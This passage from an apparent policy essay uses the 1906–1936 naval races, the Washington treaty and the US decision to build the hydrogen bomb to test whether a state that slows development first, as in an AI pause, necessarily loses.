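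Mueller adds that a government can threaten retaliation for a missile strike on a data centre, but may not be able to prove who corrupted a training run or killed an engineer. Alongside threats, he considers protecting the sites and offering the rival something, such as information or a share of the technology. Because repeated attacks between nuclear powers are dangerous, such offers seem more promising than sabotage as a lasting arrangement.

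### Using AI and inventing it

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, has argued since *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that inventing a weapon matters less than being able to adopt it. Adoption takes money and organisational change, and armed forces often struggle more with the organisational change. The British navy built the first flat-topped aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies did more to reorganise themselves around carriers. Paul Scharre makes a similar case for AI in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), which lists four sources of advantage: data, computing power, talent and institutions that can put the technology to use.

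Several of the security officials interviewed by Pruet and colleagues agreed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process", and compared a force that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Pruet and colleagues note that factories at first used electricity only to replace a central steam engine, and so missed most of its value.

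Replicator's shortfall and the rapid changes in Ukraine both fit this view. Ukraine has no leading AI laboratories, but it learned to use drones faster than richer countries because its soldiers, engineers and manufacturers corrected each other's mistakes every week. Access to better AI models would not have given a peacetime army the same experience.

AI might eventually remove part of the obstacle by planning the reorganisation, writing the manuals and operating the weapons itself. Until then, a military that still has years of existing technology to absorb would lose little from a pause in developing frontier models. Parrack's version of a slowdown would hold back the development of new models while companies and armed forces kept deploying the ones they have. On Horowitz's view, most of the military gains available in the next few years would come from that deployment.

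## The naval races of 1906 to 1936

Two periods of battleship building test the claim that the side that slows first loses. From 1906 to 1908 Britain cut its building programme while Germany increased its own. From 1922 to 1936 the five strongest naval powers jointly limited their building under a treaty.

### The ship that made Britain's own fleet obsolete

HMS *Dreadnought* joined the British navy in December 1906. It carried ten 12-inch guns and could fire eight of them to one side, while earlier battleships usually carried four heavy guns and a mixture of smaller ones. Gunners corrected their aim at long range by watching where shells splashed, and splashes from guns of several sizes were hard to tell apart. Using heavy guns of a single size removed that problem. Steam turbines drove the ship at 21 knots, about three knots faster than older battleships, so its captain could choose the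 range and keep to it. Lord Cawdor, who had run the Admiralty until the end of 1905, told the House of Lords that one such ship carried the armament of at least two of the best battleships afloat (Hansard, 1906).

Britain had the most to lose from the new type of battleship because it owned more of the outdated ships than anyone else. Sondhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, argues that the new type wiped out Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany an opening. But holding back would not have preserved that advantage for long, because the United States and Japan were already working on similar ships. By moving first, Britain gained a lead of about a year.

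### Britain slows down

Cawdor had recommended starting four capital ships a year. These were battleships or battlecruisers, which had similar guns but less armour, which made them faster. The Liberals won a landslide in January 1906, many of them after promising to spend less on arms and more on social programmes. In July their government cut that year's programme from four ships to three. Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1906-7* (1906) shows that the government also planned only two for the following year, and would add a third if the coming peace conference at The Hague failed to agree on reducing armaments.

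Edmund Robertson, who presented the cuts, said the navy's strength was overwhelming and foreign building seemed slower than expected. He also wanted to show the conference that Britain was sincere. Lord Brassey, a naval expert, hoped other countries would follow. Arthur Lee, for the opposition, replied that foreign programmes had grown since January, and that some people abroad saw the offer as a world empire's attempt to stop its rivals from growing.

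The Hague conference failed, and Britain built the third ship. Britain then cut the next year's programme to two ships. The table, compiled from Sondhaus's list of ships, shows how many capital ships of the new type each country ordered.

| Budget year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 3 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 10 | 4 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 |
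| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 |
| 1912–13 | 5 | 2 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 |

The German figure for 1906–07 includes the *Blücher*, which some historians don't count as a battlecruiser. Australia and New Zealand paid for two of the ten British ships of 1909–10.

In the three years of cuts, Britain ordered eight ships instead of the 12 Cawdor had planned, and Germany ordered ten. Britain made the cuts unilaterally, apart from the one ship that depended on the conference, and Germany did not match them.

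### Did the cuts encourage Germany?

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. Naval strategists of the time thought such a fleet had an even chance in battle, and Tirpitz expected it to force Britain to treat Germany as an equal. Seligmann (2016) explains in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* that if Germany had 60 battleships, Britain would need at least 90 to be sure of winning, and Tirpitz believed Britain could neither pay for nor crew that many.

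In November 1907 the German government published a new navy bill, and the Reichstag, the German parliament, passed it early the next year. The law shortened the service life of a battleship from 25 years to 20, so replacements came due sooner. Germany would start four large ships a year from 1908 to 1911 and two a year from 1912 to 1917. Later parliaments could not easily cut the programme, whereas the British parliament voted on new ships every year.

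Sondhaus blames British complacency for making the law possible, and Tirpitz did propose it after the first British cuts. But the plan for a fleet of about 60 large ships was older than the cuts, and Tirpitz had always intended to reach that size in stages so that no single step would alarm Britain or the Reichstag. The cuts may have made this step easier, but there is little sign that they gave him the idea.

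Historians also disagree about whether the cuts were a response to Germany. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, argues that British building depended more on France and Russia until well after 1906, and that Germany became a primary concern only around 1908. Some revisionist historians go further and argue that the German fleet never worried the British navy's leaders much, and that the Admiralty used the public alarm to get money. Seligmann rejects this because Japan had destroyed most of Russia's fleet in 1904 and 1905, British naval intelligence had been studying the German danger since about 1900, and by August 1914 Britain had ordered 32 battleships of the new type to face Germany across the North Sea. His case is convincing for the years after 1908, but Bönker's account fits 1906 better. On that account, Britain could make the cuts partly because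 its other rivals had become weaker, so the German government had no particular reason to read them as an offer.

The table is also evidence that the two sides did not simply copy each other. Germany ordered four ships a year both when Britain ordered two and when Britain ordered ten, because German law set the number. British building may have had more effect on what Germany did afterwards, because Tirpitz had secretly planned another law to prevent the drop to two ships a year in 1912, but the law he got that year added only a few ships.

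### The scare of 1909

Late in 1908 British officials learned that German yards were collecting materials for ships before the Reichstag's money for them was due. Krupp, which made the guns and armour, had expanded its works, and the German government was buying unusual amounts of nickel. Herbert Asquith, the prime minister, told parliament in March 1909 that Germany might have 17 capital ships of the new type by the spring of 1912. Arthur Balfour, the opposition leader, put the number at 21. Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that Germany would have 13, and not until late 1912.

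According to Sondhaus's list, Germany had nine dreadnoughts in April 1912, or ten with the *Blücher*. It had started only one ship early, by a month. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, had proposed letting each country's naval attaché inspect the other's shipyards, which would have settled the matter. Tirpitz refused because he wanted to hide the size and quality of his ships, though he did not mind Britain knowing how many he was building. This was the conflict between inspection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

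The Admiralty wanted six new ships, then eight. Crowds and newspapers took up the slogan "we want eight, and we won't wait". The cabinet compromised on four, with four more to follow if Germany made them necessary, then in July asked parliament for all eight. David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, paid for them and for old-age pensions with higher taxes, mostly on the rich. Germany's chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, could not get a comparable tax through the Reichstag and resigned.

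One year's orders therefore made up for three years of cuts. This was possible because British yards had kept the capacity to build eight ships a year, and because a battleship took two to three years to finish, which left time to respond. If Britain had stayed at two ships a year, it would have had about 16 finished ships in late 1913 against Germany's 17, based on Sondhaus's completion dates.

### Why Germany refused a holiday

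Britain and Germany came close to agreeing on numbers. By the end of 1909 Tirpitz was willing to accept a ratio of three British ships to two German ones, and the Admiralty wanted 16 to 10. Sondhaus thinks the race would probably have ended if numbers had been the only issue. But in return the German government wanted Britain to promise to stay neutral in a European war, which would have undone Britain's understandings with France and Russia. Grey wanted a naval agreement with no such conditions.

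Winston Churchill, who took charge of the Admiralty in 1911, tried to slow the naval race without negotiations. On 18 March 1912 he told parliament that Britain would build two ships for every one that Germany added to its programme. He also offered a "holiday" in which Britain would skip its five ships for 1913 if Germany skipped its three. Maurer (2014) describes two more offers, on 26 March and 18 October 1913, in which Britain would have dropped four ships and Germany two. Churchill estimated that this would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

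On numbers the terms were fair, and the two-for-one exchange even slightly favoured Germany, which had more than half as many ships as Britain. But a holiday would also have frozen Germany in second place. The German leaders had several other reasons to refuse:

- Kaiser Wilhelm II said that such an arrangement was possible only between allies, and that Britain had no right to a say in the size of his fleet.
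- Tirpitz feared that the offer would encourage opponents of his spending in the Reichstag and the treasury. In 1912 the Social Democrats, who voted against naval increases, had become the largest party.
- Shipyards would have had to dismiss workers. Auckland Star's *Holiday Proposal* (1913) reports that some Berlin newspapers also suspected Churchill of wanting time for British yards to clear their backlog.
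- The German government wanted a political agreement first and limits on ships afterwards.

Bönker regards Churchill's talk of naval holidays as pure propaganda. Maurer thinks Churchill meant it, but quotes a letter of May 1914 in which Churchill admitted that he did not expect an agreement. Churchill also needed Liberal votes for a larger navy, and a German refusal helped him get them. He could have wanted those votes and still been willing to honour the offer, and Germany could have tested whether he was by delaying just two ships.

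### Who won, and when

By the end of June 1914 Britain had completed 29 capital ships of the new type and Germany 17. Including ships under construction when war broke out, Bönker counts 45 for Britain and 26 for Germany. Germany's total was 58 percent of Britain's, short of the two-thirds Tirpitz wanted.

Bönker thinks the race was decided almost as soon as it began, because Britain could raise more money than Germany. Sondhaus dates the decision to the spring of 1910, when Britain had started all eight ships, and notes that Tirpitz had nearly conceded in private in May 1909. Other historians date the end to 1912, when Germany began to put its army first. The Kaiser was still asking for more ships in 1914. The historians disagree partly about whether a race ends when one side can no longer win or when it stops trying.

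Britain had slowed first and still won the shipbuilding race, but its lead did not prevent war. Bönker argues that the race poisoned Anglo-German relations and limited what diplomats could do, but did not cause the decision for war in 1914. This is more plausible than Sondhaus's claim that Britain's determination to stay ahead made war with Germany inevitable, which goes well beyond his evidence from 1908 to 1910. During the war, the larger British fleet kept the German one mostly in port. Germany did far more damage with submarines, which had played little part in the race.

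### The Washington treaty

A new race began as soon as the war ended. German crews had sunk their own fleet in a Scottish harbour in 1919, but the United States was building 16 capital ships and Japan planned to have 16 modern ones. Britain was designing larger ships in response.

On 12 November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships he wanted each country to scrap. His list for the United States, Britain and Japan came to 66 ships, built or under construction, totalling nearly 1.9 million tons. The final list was a little shorter. Japan insisted on keeping the nearly finished *Mutsu*, so the United States completed two more ships and Britain got permission to build two. The US Navy sank one of its own unfinished battleships, the *Washington*, as a target in 1924.

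The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. It set these limits on total tonnage:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The signatories also agreed not to start building any capital ships for ten years, except for two British ships and a few French and Italian replacements.

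### Why agreement was possible in 1922

The race had become too expensive. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy, and Britain owed the United States large war debts. The United States could have outbuilt both, but Congress did not want to pay for it. The situation was closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, because each government had good reason to prefer a general halt even to winning.

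Cheating on the number of battleships was also nearly impossible. The treaty had no inspectors, but building a battleship required a large slipway, thousands of workers and about three years. Attachés, journalists and businessmen could see the ship long before it was ready to fight, and the other countries could then start ships of their own.

The hardest argument was over Japan's share. Japan's delegates asked for 70 percent of American strength because Japanese planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack them would need to be 1.5 times the size of theirs to win. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be only 1.43 times as large as Japan's, but at 60 percent it would be 1.67 times as large.

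Hughes knew the Japanese would settle for less because Herbert Yardley's codebreaking office, later famous as the Black Chamber, was reading telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation. A telegram of 28 November told the delegates to avoid a breakdown, to fall back to 65 percent, and to accept 60 as a last resort if the United States agreed not to strengthen its Pacific bases. Hughes held out for 60 percent and got it. In exchange, the United States promised not to add fortifications in Guam or the Philippines, and Britain made a similar promise about Hong Kong.

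The intercepts probably affected the ratio more than they affected the decision to sign, since Tokyo had already decided that a failed conference would be worse than signing. But Yardley described them in a 1931 book that sold very well in Japan and gave opponents of the treaty there proof that the Americans had taken advantage of their country.

### What the treaty left unlimited

The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could have. Cruisers of exactly that size soon became the standard, and the powers began to compete in building them. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to stop the competition. Britain wanted about 70 cruisers, many of them small, to guard its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer and larger ones that could cross the Pacific.

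The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed this gap for the three largest navies. It allowed the United States 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and limited smaller cruisers, destroyers and submarines by total tonnage. It also extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936. France and Italy did not accept the main limits.

Designers looked for weapons that the treaties did not limit. Most warships under 600 tons did not count toward the limits, so Japan armed small torpedo boats almost as heavily as destroyers. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934, killing about 100 of its crew. Japan also invested in long-range land-based bombers, which no naval treaty covered. Missile treaties later led to similar shifts toward unrestricted weapons.

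Italy and Japan broke the treaty by building several cruisers that were at least 10 percent over its weight limit. Other countries could easily count ships but could not weigh them. Britain got good evidence about one Italian cruiser, the *Gorizia*, only because an explosion forced it into a British dock at Gibraltar in 1936. The extra weight gave the cruisers more armour or weapons than their rivals, but the violations were too small to change the balance between the fleets.

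### Japan leaves

The Japanese navy had been divided over the treaty from the start. Katō Tomosaburō, the admiral who led the delegation, thought that Japan could not afford a war with the United States and that the Americans could build far more ships without the treaty. His opponents saw the ratio as an insult and a danger. They gained influence after the London treaty, and in November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister who had approved it. Japan seized Manchuria from China the next year.

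On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. It walked out of the Second London Naval Conference in January 1936, and the Washington and London limits on its fleet expired on 31 December that year.

Japan's designers had begun work in 1934 on a battleship far over the limit. The *Yamato* displaced about 64,000 tons and carried nine 18.1-inch guns. The builders hid it behind huge screens of rope matting. The United States and Britain knew that Japan was building battleships, but they underestimated how large these were and did not learn the *Yamato*'s true size until after the Second World War.

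Even so, Japan gained no head start. Britain began building the *King George V* on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired. The United States began the *North Carolina* that October, a week before Japan began the *Yamato*, and had it in service eight months before the *Yamato*. Britain and the United States had time to respond because Japan had given two years' notice and battleships took a long time to build.

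### Fourteen years of restraint, or fourteen years of weakness?

Defenders of the treaty say it prevented a battleship race for fourteen years and saved all three large navies a lot of money. Critics say it weakened the countries that kept it. British and American yards and armour works lost orders and skilled workers, and in 1938 Britain had to order armour plate from Czechoslovakia. Both countries also designed their first new battleships to a 35,000-ton limit that Japan had abandoned. Guam and the Philippines were poorly defended when Japan attacked them in December 1941.

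The critics' best point concerns the bases, because the treaty itself forbade the work on them. But Congress might not have paid for that work anyway, and it did little after the ban lapsed. Much of the other weakness was voluntary, since Congress did not authorise all the cruisers and destroyers the treaties permitted until 1934. The Depression would have cut naval spending even without the treaties.

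The comparison also has to include what Japan would have built without a treaty. In 1922 Japan was straining hardest to keep up, so an open race might have left its fleet at less than 60 percent of the American one, but only if American voters had been willing to pay for the race in peacetime. They were willing by July 1940, after the fall of France, when Congress voted to expand the navy by about 70 percent. Japan attacked in 1941 partly because its leaders expected to be hopelessly outnumbered once those ships were finished.

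The treaty also accidentally steered the navies towards a more useful weapon. It let the United States and Japan convert some of the capital ships they had to give up into aircraft carriers. Two of the Japanese carriers, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The *Yamato*, which Japan had left the treaties to build, hardly ever fired its main guns at enemy ships. American carrier aircraft sank it in April 1945.

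## The atomic monopoly and the decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The naval treaties divided up a weapon that every signatory already had. The atomic bomb gave the United States a more extreme lead, because no other country had one from July 1945 to August 1949. When the monopoly ended, the American government had to decide whether to develop the far more powerful hydrogen bomb or hold back and risk the Soviet Union building it first. This decision is probably the closest historical parallel to the one that advocates of racing describe for AI.

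### A monopoly of a few dozen bombs

For most of those four years the United States had very few bombs. The American figures in the table are official, and the Soviet ones are later estimates by outside researchers.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
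| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |

In mid-1948 the United States stored its atomic bombs as parts. A team of specialists needed about two days to assemble one, and only about 30 B-29 bombers had been modified to drop them.

That year communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and on 24 June the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent 60 B-29s to Britain as a warning, though none of them could carry atomic bombs. American and British aircraft supplied the city until Stalin lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949, having got almost nothing he wanted. The atomic monopoly did not stop him from starting the blockade. It may have kept him from shooting down the transport aircraft, but he had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after the last one.

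American officers doubted that the atomic bomb could win a war against the Soviet Union. In May 1949 a committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But it thought the Soviet government would not surrender, and that the Red Army could still overrun much of Western Europe. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war against Germany without surrendering. The atomic monopoly would therefore probably not have decided a campaign in Europe in 1949. A thousand bombs might have been enough, but the United States did not have that many until after the monopoly had ended.

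### The Baruch Plan

The United States offered to give up its monopoly. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations, based on ideas from a group that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. No country would have its own nuclear power plant, so inspectors would not have to work out whether one was secretly making bomb material. A government that seized a plant from the authority would reveal its intentions. Baruch added that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

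Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months of the ban taking effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. International controls would come later, and the veto would stay.

The order mattered because each version left one side exposed during the transition. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own project while the United States still had bombs. Even afterwards, only the Americans would have known from experience how to make them. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs with no way of checking whether a secret Soviet project was continuing. The Soviet Union did have such a project, which Stalin had set up a committee to run in August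 1945, and its first reactor started up on 25 December 1946. Five days later the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan then had no chance in the Security Council.

Gromyko made a small concession in June 1947, offering periodic inspection of declared plants. Inspectors would still have found secret plants only by chance. Stalin would probably have refused any arrangement that left him without a bomb, but the United States didn't make acceptance easy. It kept producing bombs throughout the talks and tested two in the Pacific in July 1946.

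### How the Soviet Union caught up

Espionage helped to start the Soviet project and then to speed it up. A review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books says that Soviet intelligence obtained the Maud Report, in which British scientists concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. In 1942, while German armies were advancing into the Soviet Union, the report and news of German nuclear work made Stalin seriously consider resuming nuclear research. He gave the project few resources until the United States used the bomb on Japan. He then told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, to ask for whatever he liked, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which also describes Holloway's findings. The American lead had become visible to everyone, and Stalin tried to end it as fast as he could.

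After the war, an officer who joined the Soviet department for atomic espionage found about 10,000 pages of mostly American reports in its safes, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a summary of Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb. Kurchatov compared such material with his own team's results, both to check their work and to judge whether the Americans had planted false information. The first Soviet bomb was a copy of Fat Man, the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

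Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years on its first atomic bomb. It can't have saved much more, because in 1951 the Soviet Union tested a design of its own that weighed about half as much as Fat Man and was nearly twice as powerful. Finding and processing enough uranium took much of the time, and stolen documents were of limited help with that.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The physicist Herbert York points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that this was four years and six weeks after the first American test, and that in 1945 most American atomic scientists had expected a gap of four or five years. Few officials remembered that forecast. The Central Intelligence Agency had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

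Paper filters on American and British weather aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the test. The Modern War Institute recounts that some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the monopoly was over until they had seen more evidence. The institute doubts that the first superintelligence would leave any comparable trace. Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), notes that the detection system was only just ready in 1949, and that the Soviet government said nothing about the test until Truman announced it.

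### The advisers' case against the "Super"

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb, which Americans then called the Super, uses an atomic bomb to make light ones fuse. Scientists at Los Alamos had studied the idea for seven years at low priority and had no workable design. After the Soviet test, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whether to start an all-out effort to build one. Oppenheimer chaired the committee's meeting on 29 and 30 October 1949. Eight of the nine members attended, and all eight recommended against an all-out effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

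In the same report, they supported other nuclear weapons. They asked for more production of bomb material and more work on atomic weapons for battlefield use. They also favored "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes an ordinary atomic bomb more efficient. They thought an imaginative effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years.

The committee objected to the hydrogen bomb because nothing limited its size. Deuterium, the main fuel, was cheap, and adding more of it would make a larger explosion. The committee expected the bomb to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs and destroy 20 to 100 times the area. The area grows more slowly than the energy, roughly as its two-thirds power. No military target required so large a bomb, so using it would mean killing enormous numbers of civilians.

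The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Oppenheimer, James Conant and four others signed a majority annex that called for unilateral restraint. They wrote that the Super "should never be produced" and hoped that the United States might set an example that limited war by holding back. At the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, Oppenheimer said that the committee's opposition had not been unqualified and permanent. But Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* records that when a lawyer read him that sentence from the annex, he agreed that it opposed the whole programme and not just a crash effort.

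In the minority annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon even more strongly, as "an evil thing considered in any light", but suggested that the president invite other countries to join a solemn pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because other countries would probably detect a test. That might be enough because, according to the main report, nobody could be confident that a design worked without testing it. A country that wanted a reliable hydrogen bomb would therefore have to break the pledge where others could detect it.

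Both annexes argued that if the Soviet Union built the bomb anyway, the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs. In October 1949 this argument was weaker than it sounded, because 170 atomic bombs could destroy only as much area as about two to eight Supers. But a single atomic bomb could already wreck the centre of a city, and much of the extra area a Super destroyed would be countryside. The argument also depended on expanding the stockpile, as the committee had recommended, and by 1953 the stockpile had grown to seven times its 1949 size.

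The majority's forecast of Soviet progress was less accurate. They thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would produce a hydrogen bomb within ten years, but it did so in six.

### The case for building it

The advocates included Edward Teller, the physicist who had promoted the Super for years; Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission; and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. In York's summary, they argued that the Soviet Union was bound to succeed eventually, and that an America that held back would at best be choosing to become a second-class power and at worst be surrendering. They saw no moral difference between the Super and other weapons. Strauss told Truman that a government of atheists would not give up the bomb on moral grounds.

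The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wrote in November 1949 that it would be "intolerable" if the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb and the United States did not. In January 1950 they called renouncing the bomb foolhardy altruism. They also worried that allies and enemies might see renunciation as a first step towards giving up all atomic weapons, on which the defence of Western Europe depended. The committee's retaliation argument didn't really address this worry, because a Soviet lead might frighten allies even if it would not cause the United States to lose a war.

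David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, and two of the other four commissioners agreed with the committee. The commissioners told Truman that they could not settle the matter themselves, in a report reproduced in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. Truman appointed Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defence to advise him. The three met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. By one official's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and said the United States had no choice. He announced his decision the same day.

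Nobody had asked Stalin about a pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb. McGeorge Bundy, who served as President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. He thought they might have missed a great opportunity for workable arms control. The decision to build the bomb is therefore evidence of what the United States expected from the Soviet Union, but not of how Stalin would have answered an offer.

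### The proposal to put off the first test

Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design for the hydrogen bomb. Radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate stage of fusion fuel, which can be as large as the designer likes. The first full test was scheduled for 1 November 1952, three days before a presidential election.

That year a State Department panel on disarmament suggested postponing the test and leaving the decision to the next president, who could then propose that both countries agree never to test a hydrogen bomb. The panel's members included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had run American military research during the Second World War. Their proposal revived Fermi and Rabi's idea that other countries could police such a promise from outside. Bush thought the test would commit both countries to a new race. The defence secretary,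 Robert Lovett, wanted the proposal dropped at once, and Truman's advisers on the National Security Council rejected it in October. Bush said in 1954 that the people who had pushed the test through without trying for an agreement had a great deal to answer for.

Waiting would have been much less risky for the United States in 1952 than in 1950, because by then it had a device ready to test. If the Soviet Union had broken an agreement, the United States could have responded within months.

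The five tests that matter most to what followed were these:

| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | Two-stage hydrogen device, far too heavy for an aircraft |
| 16 November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Atomic bomb with no fusion fuel |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Layer cake | 400 kilotons | Fusion fuel in layers around an atomic bomb; an aircraft could carry it |
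| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Two-stage hydrogen bomb that could be adapted for aircraft |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | Two-stage hydrogen bomb, dropped from an aircraft |

The designers of RDS-37 had deliberately halved its yield to protect people living near the test site.

The Soviet Union was either nine months or three years behind the United States, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. Its 1953 bomb had 20 times the power of the one dropped on Nagasaki (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017, *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*), but the design could not be scaled up indefinitely. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) calls it a big boosted atomic bomb and measures the gap to 1955 instead.

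A test ban would have had the same ambiguity. The advisers opposed the Super and supported boosted bombs, and the layer cake fell between the two. The Soviet Union might have tested the layer cake and insisted that it had kept to the ban.

### York's counterfactual

York worked on the American programme and became the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which Teller had helped to found to speed up work on hydrogen bombs. In a 1975 article, York considered what would have happened if Truman had taken the advisers' advice in January 1950 and the Soviet Union had ignored the example. He assumed that the United States would have built a hydrogen bomb only after the Soviet Union had tested some kind of thermonuclear weapon.

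Until the summer of 1953, little changes. The United States goes on with boosted bombs and tests King by November 1952, probably earlier, since that test series was scheduled around the more complicated Mike. In August 1953 the Soviet Union explodes the layer cake. King is slightly more powerful, so the Soviet Union has caught up with the United States but not overtaken it.

Analysts in Washington then find traces of fusion in the fallout, and the government starts a crash programme. In reality, 33 months passed between Truman's decision and Mike. York adds about the same time to August 1953 and gets April 1956. He thinks the programme might have gone faster, because it would have had results from boosted bombs, wider political support and much better computers. He therefore puts the first American hydrogen test in this scenario between September 1955 and April 1956.

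The Soviet date is harder to estimate, so York gives two scenarios. In the worst plausible case, American restraint doesn't delay the Soviet bomb at all. In the more probable case, Soviet scientists work more slowly because no American test has shown them that a much better design exists.

| | What happened | York's most probable case | York's worst plausible case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American two-stage test | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
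| First Soviet two-stage test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| American position | 3 years ahead | about 1 to 3 years ahead | between 2 months ahead and 5 months behind |

York estimates that letting the Soviet Union go first would have meant a delay of five months at worst. He thinks a few months would not have mattered, because a country needs much longer to get from a first test to a large number of weapons, and the United States had more capacity to produce them.

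York's estimate for the American programme may be too optimistic. Teller and Ulam had their idea during the final calculations for an experiment called George, which Los Alamos had added to its plans in response to the first Soviet bomb. Hans Bethe, a physicist who worked on the bomb, regarded the discovery as partly accidental (Teller disagreed), so it might not have come as quickly in other circumstances. If the programme had taken 50 per cent longer than it did, the first American test would have come in the autumn of 1957, nearly two years after the Soviet one.

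York also compares Mike, an experiment the size of a small building, with RDS-37, a practical bomb. The United States needed 16 months to get from Mike to Bravo. If it had needed the same time after April 1956, it would have tested a practical bomb in August 1957, 21 months after the Soviet Union. It might have saved some of that time by using solid fuel from the beginning, as the Soviet programme did, but two years still seems a fairer worst case than five months.

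Even two years behind, the United States would have been far from defeated. By the two-thirds rule, RDS-37 as tested would have devastated a little over twice the area that King would, and at full yield a little over three times. The United States built about 90 bombs of the King type in 1953 and 1954. By 1955 it had some 2,400 nuclear weapons to about 200 Soviet ones, along with many more long-range bombers and air bases close to the Soviet Union. In York's alternative worlds, the United States would not have had the hydrogen bombs in that stockpile, but the atomic bombs alone would have been plenty for retaliation.

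The Joint Chiefs' fear that a Soviet lead would intimidate America's allies is harder to answer with numbers, but the years before 1949 offer some reassurance. The United States then had a complete monopoly on atomic bombs, yet could not use it to settle the dispute over Berlin. A Soviet lead in hydrogen bombs, against an opponent with thousands of atomic bombs, would presumably have been less useful.

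### Would Stalin have held back?

Andrei Sakharov, who designed the layer cake and later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, did not think the Soviet Union would have matched American restraint. In his memoirs, quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen such restraint as either a clever feint or stupidity. Either way, they would have avoided the trap and exploited the mistake. In their review of the memoirs, *Sakharov in His Own Words* (1990), his friends Eisenhower and Sagdeev found that he felt closer to Teller than to Oppenheimer in the American dispute, which embarrassed many of his admirers. Sakharov knew the programme from the inside but took no part in Stalin's decisions. According to Amok Dispatch, Holloway reached a similar view from the documents and doubts that a change in American policy would have moved a man with Stalin's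 "malevolent and suspicious personality".

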